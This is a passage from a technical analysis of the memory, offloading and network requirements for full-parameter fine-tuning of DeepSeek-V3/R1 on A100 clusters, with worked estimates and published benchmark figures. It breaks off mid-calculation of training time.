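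Long examples, such as the reasoning chains used to train R1-style models, need a lot of activation memory. At 32,768 tokens, the layer inputs take 29 GB and the activations of a single layer take about 17 GB. Offloading to host memory can remove almost all of the 29 GB from the GPU. Context parallelism, which splits each sequence across several GPUs, can reduce the 17 GB.

### Moving the optimizer to host memory

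Optimizer states are the obvious thing to offload, because the GPU doesn't need them during the forward and backward passes. Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Offload*, worked out the scheme that most later systems build on:

1. The GPU holds the 16-bit weights and runs the forward and backward passes.
2. As soon as the GPU has calculated a gradient, it sends the gradient to host memory while the backward pass continues.
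3. The CPUs run Adam on the 32-bit master weights and the two averages, which stay in host memory.
4. The server copies the updated weights back to the GPU in 16 bits.

Adam can run on the CPU, even though CPUs are far slower than GPUs, because it needs only a few operations per parameter, however many tokens are in the batch. The forward and backward passes need several operations per parameter for every token, so they stay on the GPU. Copying gradients to the CPU and weights back to the GPU moves 4 bytes per parameter in total. Ren and colleagues showed that no scheme that moves a whole category of this data off the GPU can have less traffic. Of the original 16 bytes per parameter, only the 2 bytes for weights stay permanently on the GPU.

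ZeRO-Offload was tested on a DGX-2, a server with 16 V100 GPUs of 32 GB each and 1.5 TB of host memory. A single V100 could train a model of 13 billion parameters, compared with 1.4 billion without offloading, and reached about 40 TFLOPS when training a 10-billion-parameter model. The whole server could train a 70-billion-parameter model at more than 30 TFLOPS per GPU. With ZeRO's sharding, each GPU offloads only its own slice of the gradients, so the CPUs of all the nodes share the work of updating the parameters. Training speed grew almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 128.

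The paper also proposed letting the GPUs start the next step with slightly outdated weights while the CPUs finish the update. This made training 12% to 59% faster with small batches and didn't affect the final results in tests on two small models. DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library, later dropped the option because of inconsistencies in the model.

### Disks, interleaved updates and MegaTrain

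*ZeRO-Infinity* added the server's fast solid-state (NVMe) drives, making it possible to train a trillion-parameter model on one DGX-2. Speed stayed above 40 TFLOPS per GPU for models of up to 100 billion parameters. One GPU alone could read from host memory at 12 GB/s, but when all 16 read at once, a bottleneck inside the server limited each to 3 GB/s from host memory and 1.6 GB/s from the drives.

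Keeping the optimizer on disk can slow training dramatically. In *MLP-Offload* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2025), a training step for a 20-billion-parameter model on a server with four H100s took 0.4 seconds with everything in GPU memory, 3.7 seconds with the optimizer in host memory and 67 seconds with the optimizer on disk. The paper's system spreads the offloaded data over local disks and the cluster's shared file system, and reuses what is still in host memory from the previous step. It ran up to 2.7 times as fast as DeepSpeed's disk offloading on that server.

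They also trained a 280-billion-parameter model on 32 A100s of 40 GB, in eight nodes with 512 GB of host memory each. Without offloading, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 80 such GPUs and takes 24 seconds per step. A tenth as many GPUs took 168 seconds with DeepSpeed's disk offloading, and about five times as long as the full set with *MLP-Offload*. Disk offloading therefore used fewer GPU-hours. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a system called SlideFormer. Moving data to disks cut its use of host memory by 60–80% and its speed by 30–50%. Speed rose almost in proportion to the number of drives.

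When the optimizer is in host memory rather than on disk, the CPUs tend to be the bottleneck. In *Deep Optimizer States*, Maurya, Ye and colleagues (2024) found that their server's four H100s could update about 100 billion parameters per second, while its 96 CPU cores could update only 8 billion. The GPUs have spare memory during the update because they have already discarded their activations. Their system therefore sends every second block of optimizer data to the GPUs while the CPUs update the others. This made steps 2 to 2.5 times as fast for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Part of the gain came from fixing a slow transfer in DeepSpeed, which converted gradients to 32 bits on the CPU side and so limited the copy to 2.5 GB/s on a link capable of 55 GB/s.

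*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also moves the weights off the GPU, keeping all permanent data in host memory and using the GPU only for calculation. While the GPU works on one layer, the system copies in the next layer's weights and copies out gradients. On one 80 GB A100 with 600 GB of host memory, this reached 128 TFLOPS for a model of 7 billion parameters, 122 for 14 billion, and 114, or 37% of the A100's peak, for 32 billion. DeepSpeed's host-memory offloading reached 36 and 10 TFLOPS on the two smaller models and ran out of memory on the largest.

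The largest model trained with MegaTrain had 120 billion parameters, on an H200 with 1.5 TB of host memory. MegaTrain concludes that host memory, rather than GPU memory, sets the limit. The system stores at least 12 bytes per parameter, so V3 would need about 8 TB, far more than one such server has. It currently runs on a single GPU, and a version for several GPUs with expert parallelism is future work.

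### A worked example with 96 A100s

A cluster of 12 nodes with 96 A100s of 80 GB has 7.7 TB of GPU memory, but V3's weights, gradients and optimizer states need 12.1 TB. If the master weights and the optimizer's two running averages are kept in host memory, the GPUs hold 6 bytes per parameter: 2 for the BF16 weights and 4 for a 32-bit sum of the gradients. With full sharding, this is 42 GB per GPU, which leaves 38 GB for activations and buffers. On 40 GB cards, the gradient sum would have to be in BF16 or in host memory.

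Each GPU handles 7 billion parameters. Once per step, it sends 14 GB of BF16 gradients to host memory and receives 14 GB of new weights. These transfers use PCIe 4.0, the standard link between a server's GPUs and CPUs. In practice it carries about 25 GB/s in each direction, so each transfer takes about 0.6 seconds. If the GPUs slowed each other down as much as they do in the DGX-2, each transfer would take a little over 2 seconds. The A800 has the same PCIe link as the A100, and these transfers don't use its slower NVLink.

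The CPU update takes longer. Each node has to update 56 billion parameters, and published speeds differ by a factor of four:

| Server | Parameters updated per second | Time for 56 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 96 CPU cores, four H100s (*Deep Optimizer States*) | 8 billion | 7 seconds |
| DGX-2 (*ZeRO-Offload*) | 3.9 billion | 14 seconds |
| Older server with four V100s (*Deep Optimizer States*) | 2 billion | 28 seconds |

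None of these is an eight-GPU A100 server, but the update time can be checked against memory bandwidth. Adam reads and writes about 30 bytes per parameter, or 1.7 TB per node. This takes 12 seconds at the 141 GB/s that Yuan and colleagues list for the host memory of their A100 server. A reasonable estimate for the transfers and update together is therefore about 15 seconds per step.

This matters less with larger batches, because the GPUs' work grows with the number of tokens while the 15 seconds stay the same. V3 needs about 222 billion operations per token (6 for each of its 37 billion active parameters). Assuming the GPUs reach an MFU of 20%, the cluster processes about 27,000 tokens per second.

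| Tokens per step | GPU time | Share of the step spent on offloading |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 seconds | 80% |
| 1 million | 37 seconds | 29% |
| 4 million | 2.5 minutes | 9% |
| 16 million | 10 minutes | 2% |

With the slowest CPUs in the table above, the share at 4 million tokens would be about 17%.

An MoE model needs larger batches than a dense one to keep offloading to a small share of step time, because every parameter must be updated even though each token uses only a fraction of them. A dense model of the same size would spend 18 times as long computing for the same offloading traffic, and with a batch of 4 million tokens, offloading would take only about half a percent of its step time.

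Small batches explain some of the poor published results. Maurya, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Memory Wall*, studied a 13-billion-parameter model on one H100 with just 4,096 tokens per step. The forward passes took less than 4% of the step. Backward computation usually takes about twice as long as forward computation, so the GPU was probably calculating for only about an eighth of the step. Adding up gradients over several small batches gives a larger batch without more activation memory. This works best if the sum stays on the GPU, as in the example above, whereas DeepSpeed kept it in host memory and copied it back and forth for each small batch.

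Larger batches also give fewer updates from the same data, so someone with little data may prefer a small batch and accept the delay. For example, 40,000 examples of 2,000 tokens make 80 million tokens, or 80 steps of a million tokens each. At 52 seconds per step, one pass through the data takes about 70 minutes, of which offloading takes about 20.

### How much host memory the nodes need

Offloading replaces the minimum cluster size set by GPU memory with one set by host memory. The nodes' host memory has to hold the master weights and 32-bit averages, which take 12 bytes per parameter, or 8.1 TB for V3. Storing the averages in BF16 reduces this to 5.4 TB. The table shows the number of nodes needed with all host memory available and, after the slash, with a quarter set aside for the operating system, data loading and transfer buffers.

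| Host memory per node | 32-bit averages (8.1 TB) | BF16 averages (5.4 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 GB | 16 / 21 nodes | 11 / 14 nodes |
| 1 TB | 9 / 11 nodes | 6 / 8 nodes |
| 2 TB | 5 / 6 nodes | 3 / 4 nodes |

A quarter of host memory may not be enough for some software. In the *MLP-Offload* tests, DeepSpeed's data structures took 250 to 350 GB per node, more than half of the servers' host memory.

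Host memory varies widely among A100 servers, and some have less than the 2 TB of the larger DGX A100. Maurya and colleagues say that host memory is typically about twice GPU memory, which would be 1.3 TB for eight 80 GB GPUs. For Amazon's p4de.24xlarge, a rented server with eight such GPUs, they give a ratio of about 1.6, or roughly 1 TB. Polaris, the Argonne National Laboratory supercomputer where they ran their A100 tests, has 512 GB of host memory and four GPUs per node.

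With 2 TB per node, GPU memory again becomes the tighter limit. Weights and 32-bit gradient sums take 84 GB per GPU on six nodes, which exceeds the 80 GB available. On eight nodes they take 63 GB, which would leave 17 GB per GPU, enough for full recomputation with sequences of moderate length. Eight nodes with 1 TB each would also be enough if the optimizer's averages are in BF16. By this arithmetic, using host memory lowers the minimum for full-parameter training of V3 from 15–19 nodes to about 8, or 64 GPUs.

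An owner whose nodes have less memory can use disks or buy more memory. In the 12-node example, each node would have to write 671 GB of optimizer data to disk per step. At the 4.8 GB/s that Maurya and colleagues measured on Polaris's local disks, this takes 140 seconds, nearly as long as the GPUs need to process 4 million tokens. Adding memory is the faster solution. At the $5 to $12 per gigabyte that Yuan and colleagues give for current server memory, another terabyte in each of the 12 nodes would cost $60,000 to $144,000, if the older type that A100 servers use costs about the same.

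## Traffic between GPUs and between nodes

Splitting a model across GPUs makes it fit in memory, but the GPUs then have to exchange data throughout training. The slowest part of this exchange is usually the traffic between nodes, which takes an amount of time that depends on how the software divides the model and how many network cards each node has. An A100 cluster with one 200-gigabit card per GPU has a faster network, relative to its computing speed, than a typical H100 cluster. A cluster with one card per node needs a layout that keeps nearly all the traffic inside the nodes.

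### Expert all-to-all

Each MoE layer needs two all-to-all exchanges: the dispatch, which takes token vectors to their experts, and the combine, which brings the experts' outputs back. NVIDIA gives the amount that each GPU sends in one exchange as roughly

$$T \cdot K \cdot h \cdot \frac{EP-1}{EP}$$

numbers. Here *T* is the number of tokens on the GPU, *K* the number of experts per token, *h* the length of a token vector and *EP* the number of GPUs that share a layer's experts. The fraction leaves out tokens whose experts are on the GPU that already has them.

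With 4,096 tokens, V3's 8 experts, vectors of 7,168 numbers and 64 GPUs, this comes to 231 million numbers, or 462 MB in BF16. Seven of the other 63 GPUs are in the same node, so 411 MB has to cross the network. That takes 16.4 milliseconds at 25 GB/s (200-gigabit InfiniBand) or 8.2 milliseconds at 50 GB/s (400-gigabit).

NVIDIA timed the dispatch on H100s with the same vector length, sequence length and number of experts. The table compares those times, in milliseconds, with the formula's estimates, which assume 400-gigabit network cards for the H100 and 200-gigabit cards for the A100. HybridEP is a faster exchange library from NVIDIA.

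| GPUs sharing the experts | Nodes | H100, calculated | H100, measured | H100 with HybridEP, measured | A100, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 2 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| 32 | 4 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 8 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 16.4 |

Between nodes, the standard exchange took 11% to 23% longer than calculated, so the formula gives a fair estimate. The big increase comes when the experts no longer fit in one node, and adding more nodes after that has much less effect.

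V3's 58 MoE layers require 116 exchanges in the forward pass and 116 in the backward pass. Full recomputation repeats the forward exchanges, raising the total to 348.

### Sending each token once per node

The standard exchange sends a separate copy of a token to each of its eight experts, even if several of them are in the same node. *UCCL-EP* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to avoid this. In the dispatch, the sender transmits a token once to each node that needs it, and NVLink carries it to the right GPUs. In the combine, each node adds up its experts' weighted outputs for a token and returns only the sum.

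DeepSeek designed V3's routing to limit how many nodes each token is sent to. V3 divides the 256 experts in a layer into eight groups of 32. For each token, the gating step ranks the groups by the sum of their two highest expert scores, keeps the top four groups and picks eight experts from them. In DeepSeek's training layout, each group was on its own node, so a token went to at most four nodes. The same routing rule applies when fine-tuning V3 or R1.

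If all groups are equally popular, a token's own node is one of its four destination nodes half the time, so the sender transmits 3.5 copies on average. The standard exchange transmits seven, so this halves the traffic to 205 MB, which takes 8.2 milliseconds at 25 GB/s. Sending one copy per node without the four-node rule would require about 4.6 copies.

DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts in FP8, which halves the dispatch traffic but not the combine traffic. An A100 could compress tokens to 8 bits before sending them too, but this would require extra conversion steps.

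### Overlapping traffic with computation

GPUs can calculate while data is travelling if the calculation doesn't depend on that data. Training software usually splits a batch into micro-batches, and the forward pass of one micro-batch doesn't depend on the backward pass of another. Nvidia's library therefore runs these two passes together, so the GPU works on one micro-batch while tokens of the other are on the network.

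The library also splits the backward pass through the experts into two steps. The GPU first calculates the gradient for an expert's input, which must go to other GPUs. While that gradient is being sent, the GPU can calculate the gradient for the expert's weights, which stays on the same GPU.

According to NVIDIA, unoptimized all-to-all can take up to 60% of training time in models like V3 if the experts are spread over several nodes. For V3 on H100s with DeepSeek's communication library, *DeepEP* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), it took 30–40%. Overlapping this communication with computation hid 93% of it, and the rest took less than 5% of training time. (NVIDIA's summary gives a looser figure of under 10%.) DeepEP still occupied 20 of each GPU's streaming multiprocessors (processor blocks), and matrix multiplication became about 20% less efficient. An A100 has 108 streaming multiprocessors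 and an H100 has 132, so reserving 20 would take a larger share of an A100.

### Network speed relative to arithmetic

A slow network does less harm when the GPUs are also slow. An A100 with its own 200-gigabit network card has 80 MB/s of network bandwidth per teraflop of peak BF16 compute (25 GB/s divided by 312 TFLOPS), about 1.6 times the 51 MB/s of an H100 with a 400-gigabit card (50 GB/s divided by 989 TFLOPS).

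The table applies this to V3 with 4,096 tokens per GPU, 64-way expert parallelism, no overlap, and GPUs computing at an assumed 40% of their peak. The percentages are the share of total time spent on all-to-all.

| | A100, 200 Gb/s per GPU | H100, 400 Gb/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7.3 s | 2.3 s |
| 232 standard exchanges | 3.8 s (34%) | 1.9 s (45%) |
| 232 exchanges with one copy per node | 1.9 s (21%) | 1.0 s (29%) |

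The H100 estimate of 29% is just below the 30–40% that NVIDIA reports with DeepEP, and the 45% estimate is within NVIDIA's upper limit of 60% for an unoptimized exchange. The A100 estimates are therefore probably about right too, if a little optimistic. Full recomputation would raise the 21% estimate to about 23%. In all these cases the exchanges take less time than the arithmetic, so overlapping the two could in principle hide most of the exchange time.

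The A800's slower NVLink makes little difference here. It has to pass on the tokens that arrive over the network, but it is still eight times as fast as the network card. On the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3, NVLink was only four times as fast as the network.

### Gathering sharded weights

Fully sharded training (FSDP or ZeRO stage 3) moves weights as well as tokens between nodes. V3's BF16 weights take up 1.34 TB, and each node has to receive nearly all of them for every forward pass. This takes about 7 seconds over eight 200-gigabit network cards, which together carry 200 GB/s, and about 54 seconds over one.

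The GPUs gather the weights again for the backward pass and then send out the gradients, which in BF16 are as large as the weights. The three transfers together take 20 seconds with eight cards and 161 seconds with one. FSDP repeats them for every micro-batch because no GPU has room to accumulate gradients for the whole model.

Each GPU needs enough tokens to stay busy for that long. With full recomputation, an A100 running at 40% of its peak processes about 420 of V3's tokens per second, so 20 seconds of traffic requires a micro-batch of 8,500 tokens per GPU, which is feasible. This assumes eight network cards per node. With one card, each GPU would need 68,000 tokens, which is not feasible, at least without offloading a great deal of activation memory. A dense model of V3's size does 18 times as much arithmetic per token, so it would need only about 470 tokens per GPU with eight cards.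 FSDP therefore suits dense models much better than MoE models.

Plain FSDP also runs out of memory. A single MoE layer of V3 has 11.5 billion parameters, so a GPU that gathers the whole layer needs 23 GB for its weights and another 23 GB for its gradients. In the example with 96 A100s and the optimizer in host memory, each GPU has only 38 GB to spare. Dividing the experts among the eight GPUs of each node reduces each buffer to about 3 GB, but it doesn't reduce the traffic into the node, because the node still needs every expert.

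### Nodes with fewer network cards

Many A100 servers have fewer network cards than a DGX A100, and the table shows how this affects V3 training. The all-to-all figures assume 4,096 tokens per GPU and one copy of each token per node. The arithmetic for those tokens takes 7.3 seconds, or 9.7 seconds with full recomputation.

| 200 Gb/s cards per eight-GPU node | Bandwidth per GPU | 232 all-to-all exchanges | Gathering the weights once |
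|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 GB/s | 1.9 s | 7 s |
| 4 | 12.5 GB/s | 3.8 s | 13 s |
| 2 | 6.3 GB/s | 7.6 s | 27 s |
| 1 | 3.1 GB/s | 15 s | 54 s |

Four network cards are still enough for overlap to hide the expert traffic. With two cards, the traffic takes slightly longer than the arithmetic without recomputation, and with one card it takes twice as long. *HeterMoE* (2025) measured a similar case on links of 20 gigabits per second, slightly less than one GPU's share of a single 200-gigabit card. Communication took up to 70% of training time, and overlap could not hide it because sending a token over the network took much longer than processing it on the GPU.

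### Keeping the experts inside a node

Pipeline parallelism can reduce traffic between nodes when the network is slow. If each node is one pipeline stage and holds all the experts of its layers, the all-to-all exchanges stay on NVLink. Each node then sends only its stage's outputs to the next node and receives the corresponding gradients back.

On the earlier 12-node cluster of 96 A100s, with the optimizer in host memory, each node becomes one pipeline stage with up to five MoE layers, and each GPU holds 32 experts per layer. The experts' weights and 32-bit gradient sums take 42 GB per GPU. Each GPU also keeps its own copy of the attention weights and shared experts, which brings the total to about 49 GB and leaves 31 GB for activations and buffers.

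The network then carries very little data. A pipeline transfer sends *T* · *h* numbers, or 59 MB for 4,096 tokens, and takes 2.3 milliseconds if each GPU has its own network card. The stage needs about 0.8 seconds to process those tokens. If all eight GPUs share one card, sending outputs forward and gradients back takes 38 milliseconds, less than 5% of the computing time. **One 200-gigabit card per node is therefore enough for this layout**, although it is far too slow for expert parallelism across nodes.

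The all-to-all exchanges inside the node take about 41 milliseconds per micro-batch on an A100 and 62 on an A800, or 5% and 8% of the computing time. The A800 takes longer because its NVLink is slower, but the difference is small. V3's routing rule can also reduce this traffic. If each GPU holds one of the eight expert groups, a token goes to at most four GPUs, and software that sends one copy per GPU would halve the exchange.

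The layout has a drawback. The last stage has to wait for the first micro-batch to reach it, and the first stage waits at the end of the step. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, the idle share of the time in a simple schedule is

$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

One sequence of 4,096 tokens per GPU makes a micro-batch of about 33,000 tokens. With 12 pipeline stages, the GPUs are idle for about 8% of a 4-million-token step, but about a quarter of a 1-million-token step. Pipeline training is therefore more efficient with large batches, as is offloading.

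Keeping the whole optimizer in GPU memory makes the pipeline longer, and longer pipelines have more idle time. At 14 bytes per parameter, one of V3's MoE layers takes 161 GB, so a 640 GB node has room for three and the pipeline needs about 20 nodes.

### Gradient reduction and tensor parallelism

A cluster large enough for several copies of the model also has to combine their gradients. With ZeRO stage 1, both the gradients and the updated weights cross the network. For *d* copies and *P* parameters per node, a node sends

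$$P \cdot (b_g + b_w) \cdot \frac{d-1}{d}$$

bytes, where $b_g$ and $b_w$ are the bytes per gradient and per weight. Two of the 12-node pipelines described above would have 56 billion parameters per node. With 32-bit gradients and BF16 weights, each node sends 168 GB, which takes 0.8 seconds over eight cards and 7 seconds over one. This happens once per step rather than once per micro-batch, so even 7 seconds is tolerable in a step that lasts minutes. Reinforcement learning adds another occasional transfer, of updated weights to the GPUs that generate answers.

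Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices, so that several GPUs work on the same tokens and add up their partial results. For *t* GPUs, each addition makes every GPU send about

$$2 \cdot T \cdot h \cdot \frac{t-1}{t}$$

numbers. With eight GPUs and 4,096 tokens this is 103 MB in BF16, which takes 0.3 milliseconds over an A100's NVLink, 0.5 over an A800's and 4 over a 200-gigabit card. The addition takes place at least once per layer in each direction, and the eight GPUs share 4,096 tokens instead of having 4,096 each. Tensor parallelism is therefore practical only inside a node. NVIDIA advises against using it on small experts, because the pieces become too small for efficient multiplication. DeepSeek trained V3 without it.

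### Communication software for the A100

The fastest exchange libraries rely on features of newer GPUs. The current version of *DeepEP* requires a Hopper GPU, such as the H100, or another GPU that supports Hopper's instruction set. The A100 belongs to the older Ampere generation and doesn't support that instruction set, so A100 clusters cannot use this version. It reduces the number of streaming multiprocessors needed for V3-style training from 24 to between 4 and 6.

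DeepEP's first version listed Ampere among its supported GPUs, but it probably did not support Ampere for traffic between nodes. In April 2026 the developer jason9693, in *[build] Add A100 support*, proposed a version of slime, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning, that runs on A100s. It builds DeepEP without the Hopper features and without NVSHMEM, the library that DeepEP's first version used to send data between nodes, so this build of DeepEP should work only inside a node. The proposal adds about 7,500 lines of patches, scripts and examples, and its example model has 30 billion parameters and V3's architecture. NVIDIA tested a 2.10 release of NVSHMEM on the A100, so supporting traffic between A100 nodes would require changes to DeepEP's own code rather than to NVSHMEM.

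None of DeepEP's techniques strictly needs a Hopper GPU. Mao and colleagues built a replacement in which the GPU passes short instructions to the server's CPUs, which operate the network card. Like DeepEP, it sends one copy per node. On 128 AMD GPUs, it trained a version of V3 cut down to 379 billion parameters up to 45% faster than AMD's own framework did. They also ran it on Nvidia GPUs, but their tests don't establish that it works on the A100. In *NCCL EP*, Goldman, Boker and colleagues (2026) added similar functions to NCCL, Nvidia's standard communication library, and tested them on H100s.

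A100 owners can always fall back on NCCL's ordinary all-to-all, which Nvidia's training library supports. By the estimates above, training V3 across nodes this way would take about a fifth longer than with one copy per node, if communication doesn't overlap with computation. That slowdown is tolerable, and it hardly applies when all experts are inside a node.

### Measurements on A800 and A100 clusters

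*MoNTA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) improves expert traffic on 16 A800s using only ordinary communication operations. It builds on a tensor-parallel layout, in which the GPUs of a group hold identical token vectors. Microsoft's DeepSpeed library could send all the duplicates across the network. In MoNTA, each GPU sends only its own share of the vectors to the other node, and the receiving GPUs then exchange shares over NVLink. MoNTA also splits the data into chunks so that NVLink can distribute one chunk while the network carries the next. Each chunk adds a fixed delay, so a performance model chooses how many to use.

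With eight-way tensor parallelism, all-to-all became up to eight times as fast as in DeepSpeed, about as expected from removing eightfold duplication. The latency of the whole training step improved by only 13% for a model with two 70-billion-parameter experts and sequences of 8,000 tokens. V3 has many more and much smaller experts, and therefore more traffic per unit of arithmetic, so the 13% is a poor guide to how much V3 would gain.

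The largest published test of A100s with little network bandwidth per GPU is Fire-Flyer 2, DeepSeek's own cluster of about 10,000 A100s. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes nodes with eight 40 GB PCIe A100s, 512 GB of host memory and one 200 Gb/s network card. DeepSeek chose this design in 2021, when most of the models it trained were small. The cluster needed 122 network switches, compared with 1,320 for a DGX A100 cluster of similar size, and cost about half as much. Its GPUs reached 83% of the speed of a DGX A100's GPUs in matrix multiplication.

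The network card did not reach its nominal speed because the servers' processors limited transfers between a GPU and the card to about 9 GB/s. NCCL reached only 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s when adding up gradients across nodes. DeepSeek wrote its own software, HFReduce, which copies the gradients to host memory, where the CPUs add them up before sending them on. HFReduce reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s, and more than 10 GB/s after DeepSeek connected the GPUs in pairs with NVLink bridges. At 9 GB/s, gathering V3's weights once would take about two and a half minutes, compared with 54 seconds at the card's nominal speed.

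Pipeline training still worked well. DeepSeek assigned the eight GPUs in each node to different copies of the model, so they used the shared network card at different times. When An and colleagues went from 64 to 512 GPUs on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the step time fell from 64.1 to 9.7 seconds. They report 91% efficiency, but these times give about 82%.

They also trained DeepSeekMoE-16B, an early relative of V3, with ten pipeline stages. A step took 79.6 seconds on 40 GPUs, 10.7 on 320 and 6.5 on 640. Relative to the 40-GPU run, scaling efficiency was 93% on 320 GPUs and 76% on 640. The model uses about 2.8 billion parameters per token, so MFU was roughly 32% on 40 GPUs and 24% on 640. These figures suggest that the 20% assumed for V3 in the offloading example is reasonable for A100s. But a 16-billion-parameter model is small enough for each GPU to hold all the experts of its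 layers, so the test may not have sent any expert traffic through the shared card.

V3 would be much harder to train on these nodes. Most pairs of GPUs in a node have no NVLink and communicate over PCIe at 25 GB/s or less. Even if the experts were kept inside a node, the exchanges would be no faster than those between DGX A100 nodes. The 40 GB cards would also need about twice as many pipeline stages. DeepSeek's planned next generation of nodes has one network card for every GPU because all-to-all communication is so important for MoE training.

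## Supervised fine-tuning: published runs and the decensored DeepSeek-R1 releases

The most detailed public record of full-parameter fine-tuning at 671 billion parameters is ScienceOne-AI's *DeepSeek-V3/R1-617B Full Parameter Fine-Tuning Guide* (2025), whose title swaps two digits of 671. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Beijing Wenge Technology released it in March 2025. The fine-tuning ran on a cluster of H100s, and the guide includes the code and a list of settings that worked or failed.

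### The 671-billion-parameter guide

The cluster had 32 nodes, each with eight 80 GB H100s, 96 CPU cores, 2 TB of host memory and 400-gigabit InfiniBand. The nodes shared 100 TB of solid-state storage. The team extended XTuner, an open-source training framework. They used ZeRO stage 3 to shard weights, gradients and optimizer states across the GPUs, and sequence parallelism to split each long example over up to eight GPUs.

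Each run made one pass through about 100,000 training examples, with a context length of 32,000 tokens. The table lists every setting the team tried. The tokens-per-GPU column is calculated from the other settings, assuming that every example fills the context.

| Nodes | GPUs per sequence | Sequences per batch | Offloading | Learning rate | Tokens per GPU, at most | Memory per GPU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
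| 16 | 8 | 2 | yes | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 8,192 | about 30 GB | trained |
| 32 | 8 | 1 | yes | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,096 | about 32 GB | trained |
| 32 | 4 | 1 | yes | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 8,192 | about 25 GB | trained |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | yes | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 32,768 | about 30 GB | trained |
| 32 | 4 | 2 | yes | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 16,384 | about 74 GB | trained, recommended |
| 32 | 1 | 2 | yes | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 65,536 | | out of memory |
| 32 | 4 | 1 | no | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 8,192 | | out of memory |
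| 32 | 1 | 1 | no | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 32,768 | | out of memory |

When ScienceOne-AI fine-tuned V3 on its reasoning data, the loss fell from about 3.5 to about 1.2 in one pass. The team gives no benchmark scores or run times, so its guide is evidence that such a run works, but not that it improves the model.

The two failures without offloading may be due to how ZeRO stage 3 collects MoE layers. V3's weights, gradients and optimizer states take up 10.7 to 12.1 TB, or 42 to 47 GB on each of the 256 GPUs, which have 80 GB each. But if ZeRO stage 3 collects a whole MoE layer at once, each GPU needs another 23 to 46 GB for that layer's weights and gradients, bringing the total to 65 to 93 GB before activations.

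Activations probably caused the remaining failure, which occurred with offloading. Two full sequences on one GPU contain 65,536 tokens. Even with full recomputation, the stored layer inputs would take 58 GB and the activations of the layer being recomputed another 34 GB.

The team reports total memory use of about 30 GB, but one full sequence per GPU should need about 46 GB for activations alone. Most examples may have been much shorter than the limit, or the readings may not be peaks. The readings also don't rise steadily with the number of tokens. They show which settings fit in memory, but they are a poor measure of activation memory.

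The 16-node run is the most useful result for owners of smaller clusters. On each of its 128 GPUs, BF16 weights and gradients would take 21 GB and a collected layer another 23 GB. That total of 44 GB is already more than the reported 30 GB, so the software probably kept the weights in host memory too. Keeping everything there would take 670 to 760 GB per node, well within 2 TB.

This recipe, not the hardware, caused the out-of-memory failure on 32 nodes. Expert parallelism avoids gathering whole layers. With Nvidia's 256-GPU layout, full recomputation, and each 32,768-token sequence split across eight GPUs, each GPU would handle 4,096 tokens and should have just enough memory to do so without offloading.

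### What the checkpoint shows

Each checkpoint took about 7.4 TB of disk space, which provides an independent check on the memory arithmetic. At 12 bytes per parameter, V3's master copy and 32-bit averages take 8.05 trillion bytes. Linux tools usually count in powers of 1,024 and would show this as 7.3 TB. In those units, 7.4 TB is 12.1 bytes per parameter. In decimal terabytes, it would be 11.0 bytes, which doesn't match any usual combination of formats.

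The run therefore seems to have used ordinary 32-bit optimizer states rather than memory-saving compressed formats. The master copy was essential at the recommended learning rate, because the gap between adjacent BF16 values near 0.01 is about 300 times the size of a 2 × 10⁻⁷ update.

The shared storage had room for about 13 checkpoints. Converting a checkpoint to the usual format for running models took so much memory that the team suggests adding an 8 TB swap file, which lets a server use disk space as slow extra memory. They recommend 32 GPUs across four nodes to run the finished model in 16-bit precision.

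### The same recipe on A100s

An 80 GB A100 has as much memory as the H100s in the guide, so the same settings should fit if each node also has 2 TB of host memory, as the larger DGX A100 does. Based on the reported memory readings, all the working settings except the recommended one might also fit on 40 GB cards.

An A100's peak BF16 throughput is just under a third of an H100's, and its network cards often run at 200 gigabits per second rather than 400. With ZeRO stage 3, the network can limit training speed more than the arithmetic does, since moving weights and gradients takes about 20 seconds per micro-batch with eight 200-gigabit cards and 161 seconds with one.

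How much this slows training depends on how full the sequences are. Suppose the 100,000 examples average 5,355 tokens, like those DeepSeek used for R1. With the recommended settings, 32 nodes process 128 sequences per step. If each example is its own sequence, one pass through the data takes about 780 steps. The weight and gradient traffic alone then takes 4.3 hours with eight cards per node, or 35 hours with one.

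Training software can instead pack several short examples into one long sequence. This cuts the pass to about 130 steps and the time spent on traffic to 43 minutes with eight network cards per node, or just under 6 hours with one. The arithmetic takes about 80 minutes if the A100s run at 40% of their peak with full recomputation. CPU updates would add 3 to 10 seconds per step at published speeds. **On 32 well-connected A100 nodes, this recipe would therefore take a few hours per pass, even though its sharding method is poorly suited to MoE models.** A pipeline that keeps each layer's experts inside one node would avoid most of the traffic.

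### How long a pass through the data takes

For a recipe that keeps the GPUs reasonably busy, a simple formula estimates the time:

$$\text{time} = \frac{6 \times N_{\text{active}} \times D}{G \times P \times \text{MFU}}$$

$N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of active parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, $G$ the number of GPUs and $P$ the peak rate of one GPU. The 6 is the number of operations per active parameter per token in the forward and backward passes combined. MFU excludes recomputation, so a GPU that runs at 40% of its peak with full recomputation has an MFU of 30%.

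DeepSeek's own supervised data for R1 makes a good test case. The company collected 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens, or 4.31 billion tokens in total. On 256 A100s with an MFU of 20%, one pass takes

$$\frac{6 \times 37 \times 10^9 \times 4.31 \times 10^9}{256 \times 312 \times 10^{12} \times 0.2} \approx 60{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

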